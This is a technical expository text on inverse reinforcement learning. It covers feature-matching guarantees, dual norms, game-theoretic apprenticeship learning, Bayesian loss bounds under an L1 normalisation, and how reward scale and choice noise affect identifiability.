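Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, some of them deliberately dangerous. After 30 iterations the algorithm recognisably imitated every style. The weights generally made intuitive sense, though Abbeel and Ng note that their theory guarantees nothing about them. In one style, the driver kept off the road to the right and returned to the right lane only to hit cars. The driver spent 71 per cent of the time off the road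 and 29 per cent in the right lane, compared with 73 and 27 per cent for the learned policy. But the weights behind that policy were 0.056 for being off the road and 0.059 for the right lane, so anyone reading them as preferences would conclude that the driver slightly preferred the lane.

### The bound depends on the unit of reward

The guarantee that the learner loses at most ε holds only for weights with an L1 norm of one or less. If the true weights have a norm of 10, they are ten times a vector in the ball, so the bound on the loss rises to 10ε. The learner who takes route B one time in ten loses 0.15 under the weights (1/2, −1/2) and 1.5 under (5, −5). Both weight vectors describe the same preferences, and in both cases the loss is 15 per cent of the value of route A.

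The assumption ‖w*‖₁ ≤ 1 is therefore best read as a choice of unit, not a claim about how strongly the expert feels. An observer cannot tell from ε alone whether the loss would matter to the expert. Brown and Niekum (*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2017) set ‖w‖₁ = 1 because a bound on the loss would otherwise be meaningless.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a bound with the same dependence. It allows weights in an L2 ball of any radius B and bounds the learner's loss under every reward in that class. The part of the bound that comes from having only n demonstrations is 2B times an error in the estimated feature expectations, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Doubling the radius doubles this part, so keeping it the same size would take about four times as many demonstrations.

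### Dual norms and the worst case

Cauchy–Schwarz gives a valid bound for the L1 ball, but not the tightest one. Suppose the expert takes route A and the learner takes route B. The gap is μ(A) − μ(B) = (2, −1), so the loss under weights w is 2w₁ − w₂, and its largest value depends on which weights we allow.

| Allowed weights | Worst weights | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unit L1 ball | (1, 0) | 2 |
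| Unit L2 ball | (0.89, −0.45) | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| Unit L∞ ball | (1, −1) | 3 |

The largest value of w·x over all w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 is the dual norm of x. The table shows that the dual of the L1 norm is the L∞ norm, since 2 is the largest absolute entry of (2, −1). The L2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of the L∞ norm is the L1 norm. For the L1 case, the proof is

w·x ≤ Σ |w_i||x_i| ≤ (max |x_i|) × Σ |w_i| ≤ max |x_i|

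with equality when w puts all its weight on the feature with the largest gap and has the same sign as the gap.

If the true weights are in the L1 ball, the learner only has to match each feature separately to within ε to keep its loss within ε. Requiring the L2 distance to be within ε is stricter than necessary. A policy that misses each of 64 features by 0.1 has an L2 distance of 0.8 from the expert, but its worst loss over the L1 ball is 0.1. Brown and Niekum derive this tighter bound for the sphere, ‖w‖₁ = 1. The same bound holds for the ball, because the loss is linear in the weights and so reaches its maximum on the boundary. Unlike the sphere, the ball includes the zero reward. This is a problem for an algorithm that has to return a reward, but it doesn't affect the bound, because every policy has zero loss under the zero reward.

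In *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) use this idea to describe a family of methods. Each method assumes that the true cost function belongs to some class, and looks for the policy that minimises the most its cost could exceed the expert's, over all cost functions in that class. When the class is defined by weights in an L2 ball, the method is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.

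A larger class protects the learner against more possible rewards, but it also makes the learner copy more of the expert's behaviour. With a smaller class, the learner may differ from the expert in unwelcome ways. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) notes that these methods generally don't produce expert-like policies when the class is too restrictive, unless someone has designed the features very carefully. For example, if another route through the town also had features (3, 1) but crossed a motorway, the learner would have no reason to prefer A. The guarantee would still hold for every w in the ball, but it wouldn't help a walker who cares about motorways.

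### Known signs and the two-player game

Feature matching also copies the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that the guarantee keeps the learner's performance close to the expert's, whether the expert is good or bad. By assuming more about the weights, they developed a learner that can do better than the expert.

They require every weight to be non-negative and the weights to sum to one. This set, called the simplex, is the non-negative part of the unit L1 sphere. Because no weight can be negative, the analyst has to define each feature so that a higher value is never worse, for instance by scoring the absence of collisions. Abbeel and Ng's randomly drawn grid weights also lie in the simplex, although their algorithm did not use this fact.

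In the walker's example, the weights on the L1 sphere that explained the choice of A ran from (1/4, −3/4) through (1, 0) to (1/3, 2/3). Requiring non-negative weights leaves the segment from (1, 0) to (1/3, 2/3), a little under half of the original path. This requirement, rather than the walker's behaviour, rules out a negative weight on shops.

Syed and Schapire do not assume that the expert is optimal, so their learner guards against the whole simplex, including weights under which B is better than A. They treat the problem as a game. The learner chooses a mixture of policies ψ, and an opponent chooses weights from the simplex to make the learner look as bad as possible relative to the expert. The learner's best guaranteed advantage is the value of the game:

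v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same if the opponent moves first. The learner can then respond with an optimal policy for the chosen weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. So v* is never negative, and the learner can always match or beat the expert.

If the walker takes A, the value is zero, because B and C both have less parkland and the opponent can put all the weight on parks. Now imagine a second walker who takes C, which has no parks and no shops. A learner who takes A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time gets

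1/3 × (3, 1) + 2/3 × (1, 2) = (5/3, 5/3)

and beats this walker by 5/3 under every w in the simplex. No mixture can guarantee more, since an opponent who chooses (1/3, 2/3) makes both A and B worth exactly 5/3.

However, route C is not optimal under any weights in the simplex, so either the second walker is making a mistake or the assumption about signs is wrong. If this walker dislikes parks and shops equally, with weights (−1/2, −1/2), then C is the best route and the learner's mixture is worth −5/3. Whenever v* is positive, no weights in the simplex make the expert optimal, because the opponent could choose such weights and hold the learner's advantage to zero. A learner with a guaranteed advantage therefore always treats the expert's behaviour as a mistake, relying on the analyst's assumption about the signs.

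### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

The game has one column for every deterministic policy, which is far too many to solve directly. Syed and Schapire use a method that Freund and Schapire had developed for very large games:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Find the optimal policy for the current weights and compute its feature expectations.
3. Multiply each feature's weight by β^g, where β is a constant slightly below 1 and g is the learner's advantage over the expert on that feature, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
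4. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they are back on the simplex, and return to step 2.
5. After T rounds, return a mixture that gives each of the T policies a probability of 1/T.

When the learner is far ahead of the expert on a feature, the update lowers that feature's weight relative to the others, so the others count for more in choosing the next policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) classifies this update as a form of mirror descent, a general technique for optimising step by step over a constrained set, with the simplex as the set and the L1 norm as the measure of distance.

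With the second walker, the algorithm starts with weights (1/2, 1/2). Route A is then worth 2 and B is worth 3/2, so it chooses A. That puts the learner further ahead on parks than on shops, and the weight on parks falls. Once that weight drops below 1/3, B becomes the better route, the learner gains more on shops, and the weight on parks rises again. The weights eventually hover around (1/3, 2/3), with A chosen in about a third of the rounds. These weights are the opponent's best reply to the learner, and are not evidence that the walker cares twice as much about shops as about parks.

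Syed and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned mixture satisfies

value of ψ ≥ value of the expert + v* − ε

The required number of rounds grows as ln k, compared with k ln k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. If there are no other sources of error, the theorem requires 18/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ) demonstrations. The factor of k disappears because the proof needs each feature's estimate to be accurate separately, as the dual norm suggests. For the grid, this cuts the requirement from about 100,000 runs to about 14,000. Syed and Schapire believe that the same analysis applies to the projection method, so this saving doesn't come from assuming the signs of the weights. The bound is still very conservative. Brown and Niekum calculate that it needs 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee what their probabilistic bound achieves with one.

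Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm on a simulated three-lane highway with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Demonstrator | Measure | Demonstrator's result | Projection method | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Speed | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Fast | Collisions per second | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Fast | Off-roads per second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | Speed | Slow | Slow | Medium |
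| Bad | Collisions per second | 2.23 | 2.23 | 0 |
| Bad | Off-roads per second | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |

The fast driver didn't care about collisions, so its driving is optimal if only speed matters. In that case v* is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. The learner still halved the collisions without slowing down, which is better for anyone who dislikes collisions at all and no worse for the fast driver.

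The bad driver drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The learner did much better by the analyst's standards but much worse by the driver's own aims, which lie outside the simplex. The algorithm can also run without an expert if μ_E is set to zero. When run this way, it again drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road, so the bad driver's demonstrations made no difference to any of the reported results.

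### When the signs are uncertain

Assuming the signs of the weights is safest when the features are faults by definition. In *Superhuman Fairness*, Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023) train a classifier to do better than human decisions on prediction error and three measures of unfairness between groups. Few people would want more of any of these, though they may disagree about how to trade them off. A classifier that is at least as good as the human decisions on every measure is also at least as good under any non-negative weights, so nobody has to settle the trade-off first.

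Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, apply a similar standard to individual runs. Feature matching and Syed and Schapire's game both compare averages, so a mixture that sometimes performs terribly can still pass. Shah and colleagues instead compare each of the learner's runs with a demonstration, and penalise the learner for every cost on which it fails to do better by a margin. In a simulated moon landing, for example, the costs include the distance from the landing pad and the speed of rotation. If a landing is closer to the pad and rotates more slowly than the demonstration, the demonstrator should find it acceptable under any non-negative weights on those two costs. Beating every demonstration on every cost is often impossible, so the algorithm minimises the shortfall.

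If the analyst doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend listing it twice, once as it is and once with its sign reversed. Doing this for every feature and adding one that is always zero turns φ = (f₁, …, f_k) into

φ′ = (f₁, …, f_k, −f₁, …, −f_k, 0)

Non-negative weights on φ′ that sum to one can represent any weights on φ in the unit L1 ball. For example, the weights (1/2, −1/2) become 1/2 on parks and 1/2 on the negative of shops. For (1/4, −1/4), the same two features get 1/4 each and the zero feature gets the remaining 1/2.

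This restores the general case, but it roughly doubles the number of features and rules out a guaranteed improvement. Any gain on a feature is now a loss on its negative, so the learner's worst result is −‖μ(ψ) − μ_E‖∞. The learner therefore does best by making the largest gap as small as possible, which is feature matching again, with the L∞ distance that is dual to the L1 norm. An analyst who is sure of some signs can double only the other features, but even this may remove the guaranteed improvement. With the second walker, doubling shops alone reduces the guaranteed gain from 5/3 to zero, because A and B both pass shops and the walker may have chosen C to avoid them.

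## Bayesian inference on the unit L1 sphere

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds for every weight vector in the L1 ball, including those that the demonstrations make very unlikely. Brown and Niekum give up this full coverage for a much tighter bound. Instead of choosing a single reward, they use the demonstrations to infer a probability distribution over weight vectors, then bound the learner's loss under all but the worst few per cent of that distribution.

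They give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before using the robot, the hospital would want to know how far the robot's policy might fall short of the best policy by the demonstrator's standards. If the shortfall could be too large, the robot should ask for more demonstrations.

### Why the loss needs a fixed scale

The loss of a policy π under weights w is its shortfall from the best policy for those weights:

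loss(π, w) = max over π′ of w·μ(π′) − w·μ(π)

Abbeel and Ng compared the learner with the expert. Here the learner is compared with an optimal policy, so the expert's mistakes do not lower the standard.

The loss grows in proportion to the weights, as in the earlier example with (1/2, −1/2) and (5, −5), so a bound such as 0.5 has no meaning until the analyst fixes the unit of reward. Brown and Niekum do this by requiring ‖w‖₁ = 1. They acknowledge that infinitely many rewards still explain any optimal policy, and that the loss can take infinitely many values across these rewards.

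If the walker takes route A and a robot takes route B, the robot loses 2w₁ − w₂. Among the points on the L1 sphere that explain the walker's choice, this loss is 0 at (1/3, 2/3), 5/4 at (1/4, −3/4) and 2 at (1, 0). The normalisation limits the loss to at most 2, but it could still be anything from 0 to 2.

### From demonstrations to a distribution over weights

Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007. It starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each weight vector before the observer has seen any behaviour. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the likelihood, the probability of the recorded actions D under each w, to give the posterior:

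P(w | D) ∝ P(D | w) × P(w)

Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior on the L1 sphere and a softmax likelihood. The probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s is

exp(cQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(cQ(s, b))

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. The likelihood of the whole record is the product of these probabilities. The inverse temperature c says how reliable the demonstrator is. With c = 0 the actions are random, and as c grows, mistakes become vanishingly rare.

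The probability that the walker takes route A depends on the weights and c as follows.

| Weights | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | 57% | 99.3% |
| (1/2, −1/2) | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| (−1/2, −1/2) | 10% | Almost 0 |

The choice of A is evidence against the walker disliking both parks and shops, and the evidence is overwhelming if c = 10. But the choice hardly distinguishes between the first two rows, so the posterior gives them similar probabilities. A method that returned only the most likely weights would not show this uncertainty.

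More demonstrations do not necessarily make the reward identifiable. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, for its version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the posterior concentrates around the set of rewards equivalent to the true one as the data grow. When two rewards have the same likelihood, the ratio of their posterior probabilities always equals the ratio the analyst chose in the prior.

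### Drawing and exploring points on the sphere

To generate the true weights for their tests, Brown and Niekum need points spread evenly over the L1 sphere. They draw each point as follows:

1. For each feature, draw a number z uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Set x = ln(2z) if z is below 1/2, and x = −ln(2 − 2z) otherwise.
3. Divide every x by the sum of their absolute values.

For example, draws of 0.1 and 0.7 become −1.61 and 0.51, which gives the weights (−0.76, 0.24). Step 2 produces numbers with the density ½exp(−|x|). The joint density of k such numbers is exp(−‖x‖₁)/2ᵏ, which depends only on their L1 norm, so every part of the sphere is equally likely. Rescaling uniform numbers between −1 and 1 would spread the points unevenly. With two features, they would be four times as dense in the middle of each side of the diamond as at the corners.

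There is no such simple method for the posterior, so Brown and Niekum explore it with a random walk, using Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step, the algorithm goes through every pair of weights and moves 0.01 of absolute value from one to the other, in a random direction. If a weight reaches zero, it changes sign and its absolute value starts to grow again. For example, (0.3, −0.005) can become (0.3, 0.005). Each pair therefore moves around its own small diamond, and the absolute values of all the weights still sum to one.

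The algorithm then solves the MDP for the new weights and computes their likelihood. The standard version of this technique accepts the move if the likelihood has risen, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old. Over a long run, the walk visits each region of the sphere in proportion to its posterior probability. Brown and Niekum take 10,000 steps, discard the first 100 and keep every twentieth point after that, which leaves 495 weight vectors.

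One of the method's main drawbacks is that it has to solve an MDP at every step. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids this by sampling the optimal action values and calculating the rewards from them, which is much easier than calculating the optimal action values from the rewards.

### The bound on the loss

The next step is to compute the evaluated policy's loss under each sampled weight vector w. Brown (2020) points out in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this adds little work. The walk has already computed the best policy's value for each w, and the evaluated policy's value is w·μ(π), where μ(π) needs computing only once.

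Sorting the losses gives an estimate of any quantile. The α quantile, which finance calls the value at risk, is the level that the loss stays at or below with probability α. With 495 samples, the simplest estimate of the 0.95 quantile is the 471st smallest loss. This could be too low by chance, so Brown and Niekum move further up the list, to the loss with rank

r = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉

where N is the number of samples and z is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. The formula works because the number of samples below the true quantile has a binomial distribution, with mean Nα and variance Nα(1 − α). For α = 0.95 it selects the 478th loss, and for α = 0.99 the 494th, which is the second largest.

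The quantile accounts for uncertainty about the weights, given the prior and the softmax model, while the 95 per cent confidence level covers only the error from using a finite sample, which a longer walk would reduce. Neither accounts for the prior or the softmax model being wrong.

If the walker never makes mistakes, the posterior is uniform along the path of weights that explain route A. The robot that takes route B then has an average loss of 1.33, and the 0.95 quantile of its loss is 1.95, only slightly below the worst case of 2. The gap between the quantile and the worst case can be much larger with more features and more recorded actions.

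### The grid test

Brown and Niekum generated 200 random grids of 9 × 9 cells, each cell with one of eight features. The agent moved in the intended direction 70 per cent of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. They set γ to 0.9, drew the true weights uniformly from the L1 sphere, and gave the learner optimal demonstrations of 100 steps each. Since the demonstrator made no mistakes, they set c = 100.

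They compared their bound with one obtained by rearranging Syed and Schapire's formula for the number of demonstrations to give the loss. In both cases the policy came from Abbeel and Ng's projection method.

| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Grids where it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 quantile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.99 quantile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

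(Brown and Niekum's text describes the quantile figures as average bound errors, meaning the excess over the true loss. In that case the bounds themselves are slightly higher.)

Two of Brown and Niekum's figures for the older formula do not fit the stated settings: the 142.59, and the 23,146 demonstrations needed to match their own 0.94. With eight features, γ = 0.9 and 95 per cent confidence, the older formula gives about 102 for one demonstration and needs about 11,800 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The printed numbers correspond to γ = 0.95 and a confidence level of only 5 per cent. The correction halves the number of demonstrations the older formula needs, but Brown and Niekum's method still has a very large advantage.

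The older bound is also far above any loss that could occur. The rewards of two cells differ by at most |w_i| + |w_j|, which cannot exceed 1, so no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ) = 10. This limit follows from the normalisation alone, and at the stated settings the older bound falls below it only with at least 104 demonstrations.

Brown and Niekum's method can evaluate any policy, not only one learned from the demonstrations. To test this, they replaced the truly optimal policy's action with a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With one demonstration, the bounds became less reliable as the policy got worse, except at the 0.99 quantile. With nine, the bounds held in more than 95 per cent of grids even for the worst policies.

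### The driving test

In the second test, a car travels along a three-lane highway faster than the surrounding traffic. The reward has six features, one for each lane, one for each side of the road and one for collisions. The learner is given a single demonstration of 100 steps, in which the driver changes lanes at random but never hits a car or leaves the road. Brown and Niekum use their bound and the worst-case bound from dual norms to rank three policies.

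| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 0.95 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The quantile ranks the policies correctly, whereas the worst-case bound ranks the safe policy as the most dangerous. The worst-case bound depends only on the largest gap in feature expectations. The safe policy spends most of its time in one lane while the demonstrator used all three, so its gap on the lane features is large. Collisions happen on fewer steps, so even a policy that aims for other cars has a smaller gap.

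The Bayesian method assigns probabilities to reward weights based on the driver's choices. A driver who cared strongly about the right lane would be unlikely to keep leaving it, and one who did not mind collisions would be unlikely to avoid every one, so both kinds of weights get a low probability.

The demonstration came from a hand-written reward, not one drawn from the prior, so this test is more realistic than the grid in one respect. But it checks only the order of three very different policies. Brown and Niekum do not report the true losses, so we can't tell whether the bounds held.

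Brown and Niekum also used the 0.99 quantile of the loss to improve a policy. In a small grid with white and red cells, one demonstration shows that red is worse than white but not by how much. The most likely reward makes red only slightly worse, and the best policy for that reward sometimes crosses red cells. Starting from that policy, they repeatedly made the single action change that most reduced the quantile. The final policy avoids red cells because they might be much worse than white ones.

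### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

In another grid test, the demonstrator took a random action 20 per cent of the time. Values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave bounds that were usually correct and tighter than the worst-case bound. With c = 50, the bounds were often below the true loss. Earlier researchers had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrators, so 50 was not an extreme choice.

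In the walker's example, the weights (1/2, 1/2) make route A worth half a unit more than route B. If c = 5, the walker is about 8 per cent as likely to take B as A, so one trip along B is only mild evidence against these weights. If c = 50, the ratio is e⁻²⁵, or about one in 70 billion. A single mistaken trip along B then convinces the observer that the walker prefers B, and a robot that copies the mistake appears to lose nothing.

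Brown and Niekum found that the likelihood was sensitive to actions that appeared much more often than others, so they deleted duplicates. This may make mistakes more influential, because if a demonstrator takes the right action nine times in some state and the wrong one once, the two then count equally.

They left the choice of c to future work. That choice also depends on the normalisation, because c multiplies rewards whose size the analyst has fixed.

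Evidence on how much such errors matter is mixed. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar bound to let a robot decide when it has seen enough demonstrations. The rate of false positives, where the robot stops too early, stayed below 5 per cent until around 20 per cent of demonstrations were suboptimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude from a theoretical analysis that very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Their result is about the worst case, so both findings can be true.

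### What the uniform prior assumes

In the grid tests, the true weights were drawn from the method's prior. If the model of behaviour is also right, the definition of a posterior implies that its 0.95 quantile must be at least as high as the true loss in 95 per cent of cases on average. The 98 per cent success rate therefore shows that the random walk and the quantile calculation work, and the size of the bounds shows that a few demonstrations can be very informative. The tests could not show whether that prior is right for real agents.

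A uniform prior involves specific assumptions about what agents value. With eight features, the average absolute weight is 1/8, and the chance that some feature carries more than half of the total is 1 in 16. A weight of exactly zero has probability zero, whereas about 90 per cent of the weights in Abbeel and Ng's grid were zero.

Suppose that every walker in the town cares only about parks, so that the true weights are always (1, 0). A robot that takes route B then always loses 2, so the bound of 1.95, which was meant to hold 95 per cent of the time, never holds. The error is small here because there are only two features.

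The prior also gives both signs of each weight equal probability, so before any driving is observed, a driver who enjoys collisions is as likely as one who dislikes them. This is less of a safety concern, since including drivers with implausible preferences often makes the bound higher than necessary. An analyst who knows a weight's sign, as Syed and Schapire assumed, could build it into the prior and learn from fewer demonstrations.

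The bound also depends, less obviously, on how many features the analyst lists. Suppose we add the bridge that every route crosses. Its weight does not directly affect any choice or loss, but it takes up a third of the fixed total on average, leaving two thirds for parks and shops. The robot's average loss on route B therefore falls from 1.33 to 0.89, although neither the walker nor the robot has changed.

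Brown tested these bounds only with flat priors and leaves the effect of strong priors to future work. Brown also warns that the bounds concern uncertainty within the agent's own beliefs, and so may not match a person's idea of safe behaviour.

### Later tests and other priors

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses the bound to choose where a robot should ask for help. The robot requests a demonstration in the state where the 0.95 quantile of its loss is highest. In 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, this reduced the loss faster than asking at random. The true weights were again random and rescaled to an L1 norm of one, so these grids provide little new evidence about the prior.

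Their table-setting task is more informative. In one version, the robot must put a vase in the centre of a table without placing it on other objects. In the other, it must put a spoon in a bowl and ignore six distracting objects. The researchers wrote the true rewards for these preferences by hand. They measured loss as the distance between the robot's placement and the best one, which does not depend on the scale of the reward. Averaged over 100 trials, the 0.95 bound stayed above the robot's actual worst error and tightened with more demonstrations. This result is encouraging, but it covers only two preferences, and a computer generated the demonstrations from the hand-written rewards.

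For other tasks, Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the loss by the value of the best policy to get a percentage. This removes the effect of scale but not of an added constant. If the best policy is worth 10 and the robot's is worth 9, the loss is 10 per cent. Adding 90 to the value of every policy reduces the loss to 1 per cent without changing the preferences between policies.

Trinh and colleagues call thresholds in raw reward units uninterpretable, and divide instead by the gap between the best policy and a random one:

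normalised loss = (best value − robot's value) / (best value − random policy's value)

Scale and added constants cancel in the normalised loss, so multiplying the weights by ten makes no difference, and neither does changing the bridge's weight. If a random walker takes each route a third of the time, the robot on route B has a normalised loss of 0.6 under the weights (1/2, 1/2) and 1.8 under (1/2, −1/2), which is worse than choosing at random. The weights still need a fixed size, because the softmax likelihood depends on it and a uniform prior needs a bounded set.

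Trinh and colleagues use a uniform prior on the L2 sphere, which favours somewhat different weights from a uniform prior on the L1 sphere. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) also samples from the L2 sphere, but learns from rankings of demonstrations, which do not change when a constant is added to every return. Its prior settles the constant by requiring the lowest-ranked demonstration to have a return of at least zero.

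*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a Gaussian prior, which makes very large rewards unlikely without fixing the norm. It replaces the random walk with a neural network that approximates the posterior, and it can learn from raw images. Bajgar and colleagues check the approximation against samples from a slower, more exact method in random grids. This tests whether the network computes the posterior correctly but, again, not whether the prior describes real agents.

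The closest thing to a test on human values is Trinh and colleagues' study of 11 people. In its driving task, participants wrote their own weights for three lanes, collisions and dirt patches, then demonstrated the driving they wanted. The instructions suggested (1, 2, 3, −10, −5) for someone who likes the right lane and wants to avoid accidents. The robot stopped asking for demonstrations once it was 95 per cent confident that its normalised loss was at most 0.3. It needed demonstrations in a quarter of the states, and participants rated the resulting policy 4.15 out of 5 on average. Two simpler stopping rules needed demonstrations in 60 and 69 per cent of the states and scored 4.00 and 3.00, although the differences in ratings were not statistically significant.

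About 8 per cent of the driving demonstrations were suboptimal under the weights the participants wrote themselves. Since the researchers had those weights, they could have calculated each robot's true loss and counted how often it stayed within the bound. They report only the ratings and the number of states needed, so we know that people were fairly satisfied with the policies, but not whether the prior gave reliable bounds on the policies' loss.

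## Agents that make mistakes: separating the size of the reward from the noise in the choices

Brown and Niekum set the inverse temperature c by hand and fixed the L1 norm of the weights at one. Scaling c affects behaviour in exactly the same way as scaling the weights, so fixing either one alone is harmless, but fixing both assumes a particular level of noise in the agent's choices.

### Only the product affects behaviour

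With two actions, the softmax model gives the better one a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−c × gap))

where the gap is the difference between their action values. A gap of 1 with c = 2 gives 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88, and so does a gap of 2 with c = 1. In general, multiplying the weights by k multiplies every action value by k, and dividing c by k then restores every probability. However long we watch the agent, its choices determine only the product cw.

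Suppose a walker crosses the town many times, taking route A on 84.4 per cent of trips, B on 4.2 per cent and C on 11.4 per cent. Under softmax choice, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is c times the difference in value, so

- c(2w₁ − w₂) = ln(84.4/4.2) = 3
- c(3w₁ + w₂) = ln(84.4/11.4) = 2

Adding these gives 5cw₁ = 5, so cw₁ = 1 and cw₂ = −1. This walker dislikes shops as much as they like parks, which we could not have learned from someone who always took route A. We still have to decide how to divide the product between c and the weights.

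| The analyst fixes | Best-fitting weights | Predicted shares of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | (1, −1) | 84%, 4%, 11% |
| ‖w‖₁ = 1 | (1/2, −1/2), with c = 2 | 84%, 4%, 11% |
| ‖w‖₁ = 1 and c = 1 | (0.78, −0.22) | 78%, 13%, 9% |
| ‖w‖₁ = 1 and c = 10 | (0.30, −0.70) | 88%, almost 0%, 12% |

If the analyst knows c, the choices identify the scale of the weights, so also requiring the weights to have a norm of one can contradict the data. In the last two rows, no weights with a norm of one fit the choices exactly, and the fitting procedure compensates by changing the ratio of the weights. The walker seems to care far more about parks than shops when c = 1, and far more about shops than parks when c = 10.

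If the analyst doesn't know c, setting the norm of the weights to one does no harm, but c then contains all the information about scale. Suppose one walker has weights (1, −1) and c = 1, and another has weights (0.1, −0.1) and c = 10. The first cares ten times as much and chooses much less carefully. They take each route equally often, and after normalisation both have weights (1/2, −1/2) and c = 2. A low c after normalisation may therefore mean that the agent is careless or that it cares little about which route it takes.

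Many purposes don't require separating c from the size of the weights. The best route depends only on the direction of the weights, and the expected frequencies in another choice depend only on cw. The separation matters if someone reads c as a measure of competence, or the size of the weights as a measure of how strongly the agent feels.

A single c may also be too crude. Taxi drivers looking for customers, for example, may choose carefully in some districts and carelessly in others. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Jaillet, 2022) presents a method that learns a noise level for each state alongside the reward, and reports better results than earlier algorithms on human and simulated demonstrations. But every additional noise level is another unknown scale. If a driver turns left at a junction 60 per cent of the time, left may be slightly better and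 the driver attentive, or left may be much better and the driver distracted. The method can separate these explanations only because the modeller defines both the reward and the noise level as functions of specified features, so the answer depends partly on which functions the modeller allows.

### What the data leave open and what a use can tolerate

Under the test that Skalse and colleagues give, the data suffice if rewards that would produce the same data always lead to the same answer.

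Each possible reward for the walker is a point in the plane of weights. If the walker never makes mistakes, the chosen route narrows the reward down to a wedge of the plane, with a different wedge for each route. For a softmax walker, the route frequencies narrow it down to a ray from the origin if c is unknown, and to a single point if c is known. The horizontal axis separates the rewards under which the walker likes shops from those under which it dislikes them. Each ray lies on one side of the axis or along it, so we can tell from the frequencies whether the walker likes shops. We can't tell this just from knowing that route A is best, because the wedge for route A includes points on both sides of the axis.

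This gives an ordering of data sources, in which one source is less ambiguous than another if its groups subdivide the other's. Processing the data further can't reduce the ambiguity, because anything computed from the data is the same for every reward that produces those data.

Skalse and colleagues work out the groups for the standard models of behaviour, assuming unlimited data. Their Theorem 3.2 deals with an optimal policy that sometimes takes every optimal action. An observer of this policy can construct all the rewards that fit as follows:

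1. Choose any number Ψ(s) for each state, to serve as its value.
2. For each optimal action, set the expected reward so that this reward plus the discounted expected Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s).
3. For every other action, set the expected reward so that the same total falls short of Ψ(s) by any positive amount.

The observer can therefore learn from the policy which actions are best, but not by how much. In the three-room corridor, a reward that depends on the room and the action has six numbers. The observer can still choose three values for Ψ and three positive shortfalls, which also makes six. Seeing the whole optimal policy restricts the signs of the shortfalls, but the set of possible rewards remains six-dimensional.

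By Theorem 3.3, softmax policies leave far less ambiguity about the reward. Given c, the policy determines the reward except for potential shaping and what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for different outcomes of an action while keeping their expected value the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 10 have the same effect as 5 and 5. S′-redistribution adds no ambiguity if the reward depends only on the state and action.

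Positive scaling is missing from the list because the theorem takes c as given. If c is unknown, scaling comes back.

### Why noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones

The same effect appears when people compare examples of behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who sees two short stretches of behaviour with returns G₁ and G₂, and prefers the second with probability

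exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

where β plays the role of c. With enough repetitions the observer learns this probability exactly, and can then calculate the difference in return as ln(P/(1 − P))/β. If β = 1, a person who prefers the second stretch 73 per cent of the time values it 1 unit more, and one who prefers it 95 per cent of the time values it about 3 units more. Comparing a single transition with an empty stretch, whose return is zero, gives the reward of that transition. The comparisons therefore determine the reward of every possible transition, with no freedom left to shape or rescale it.

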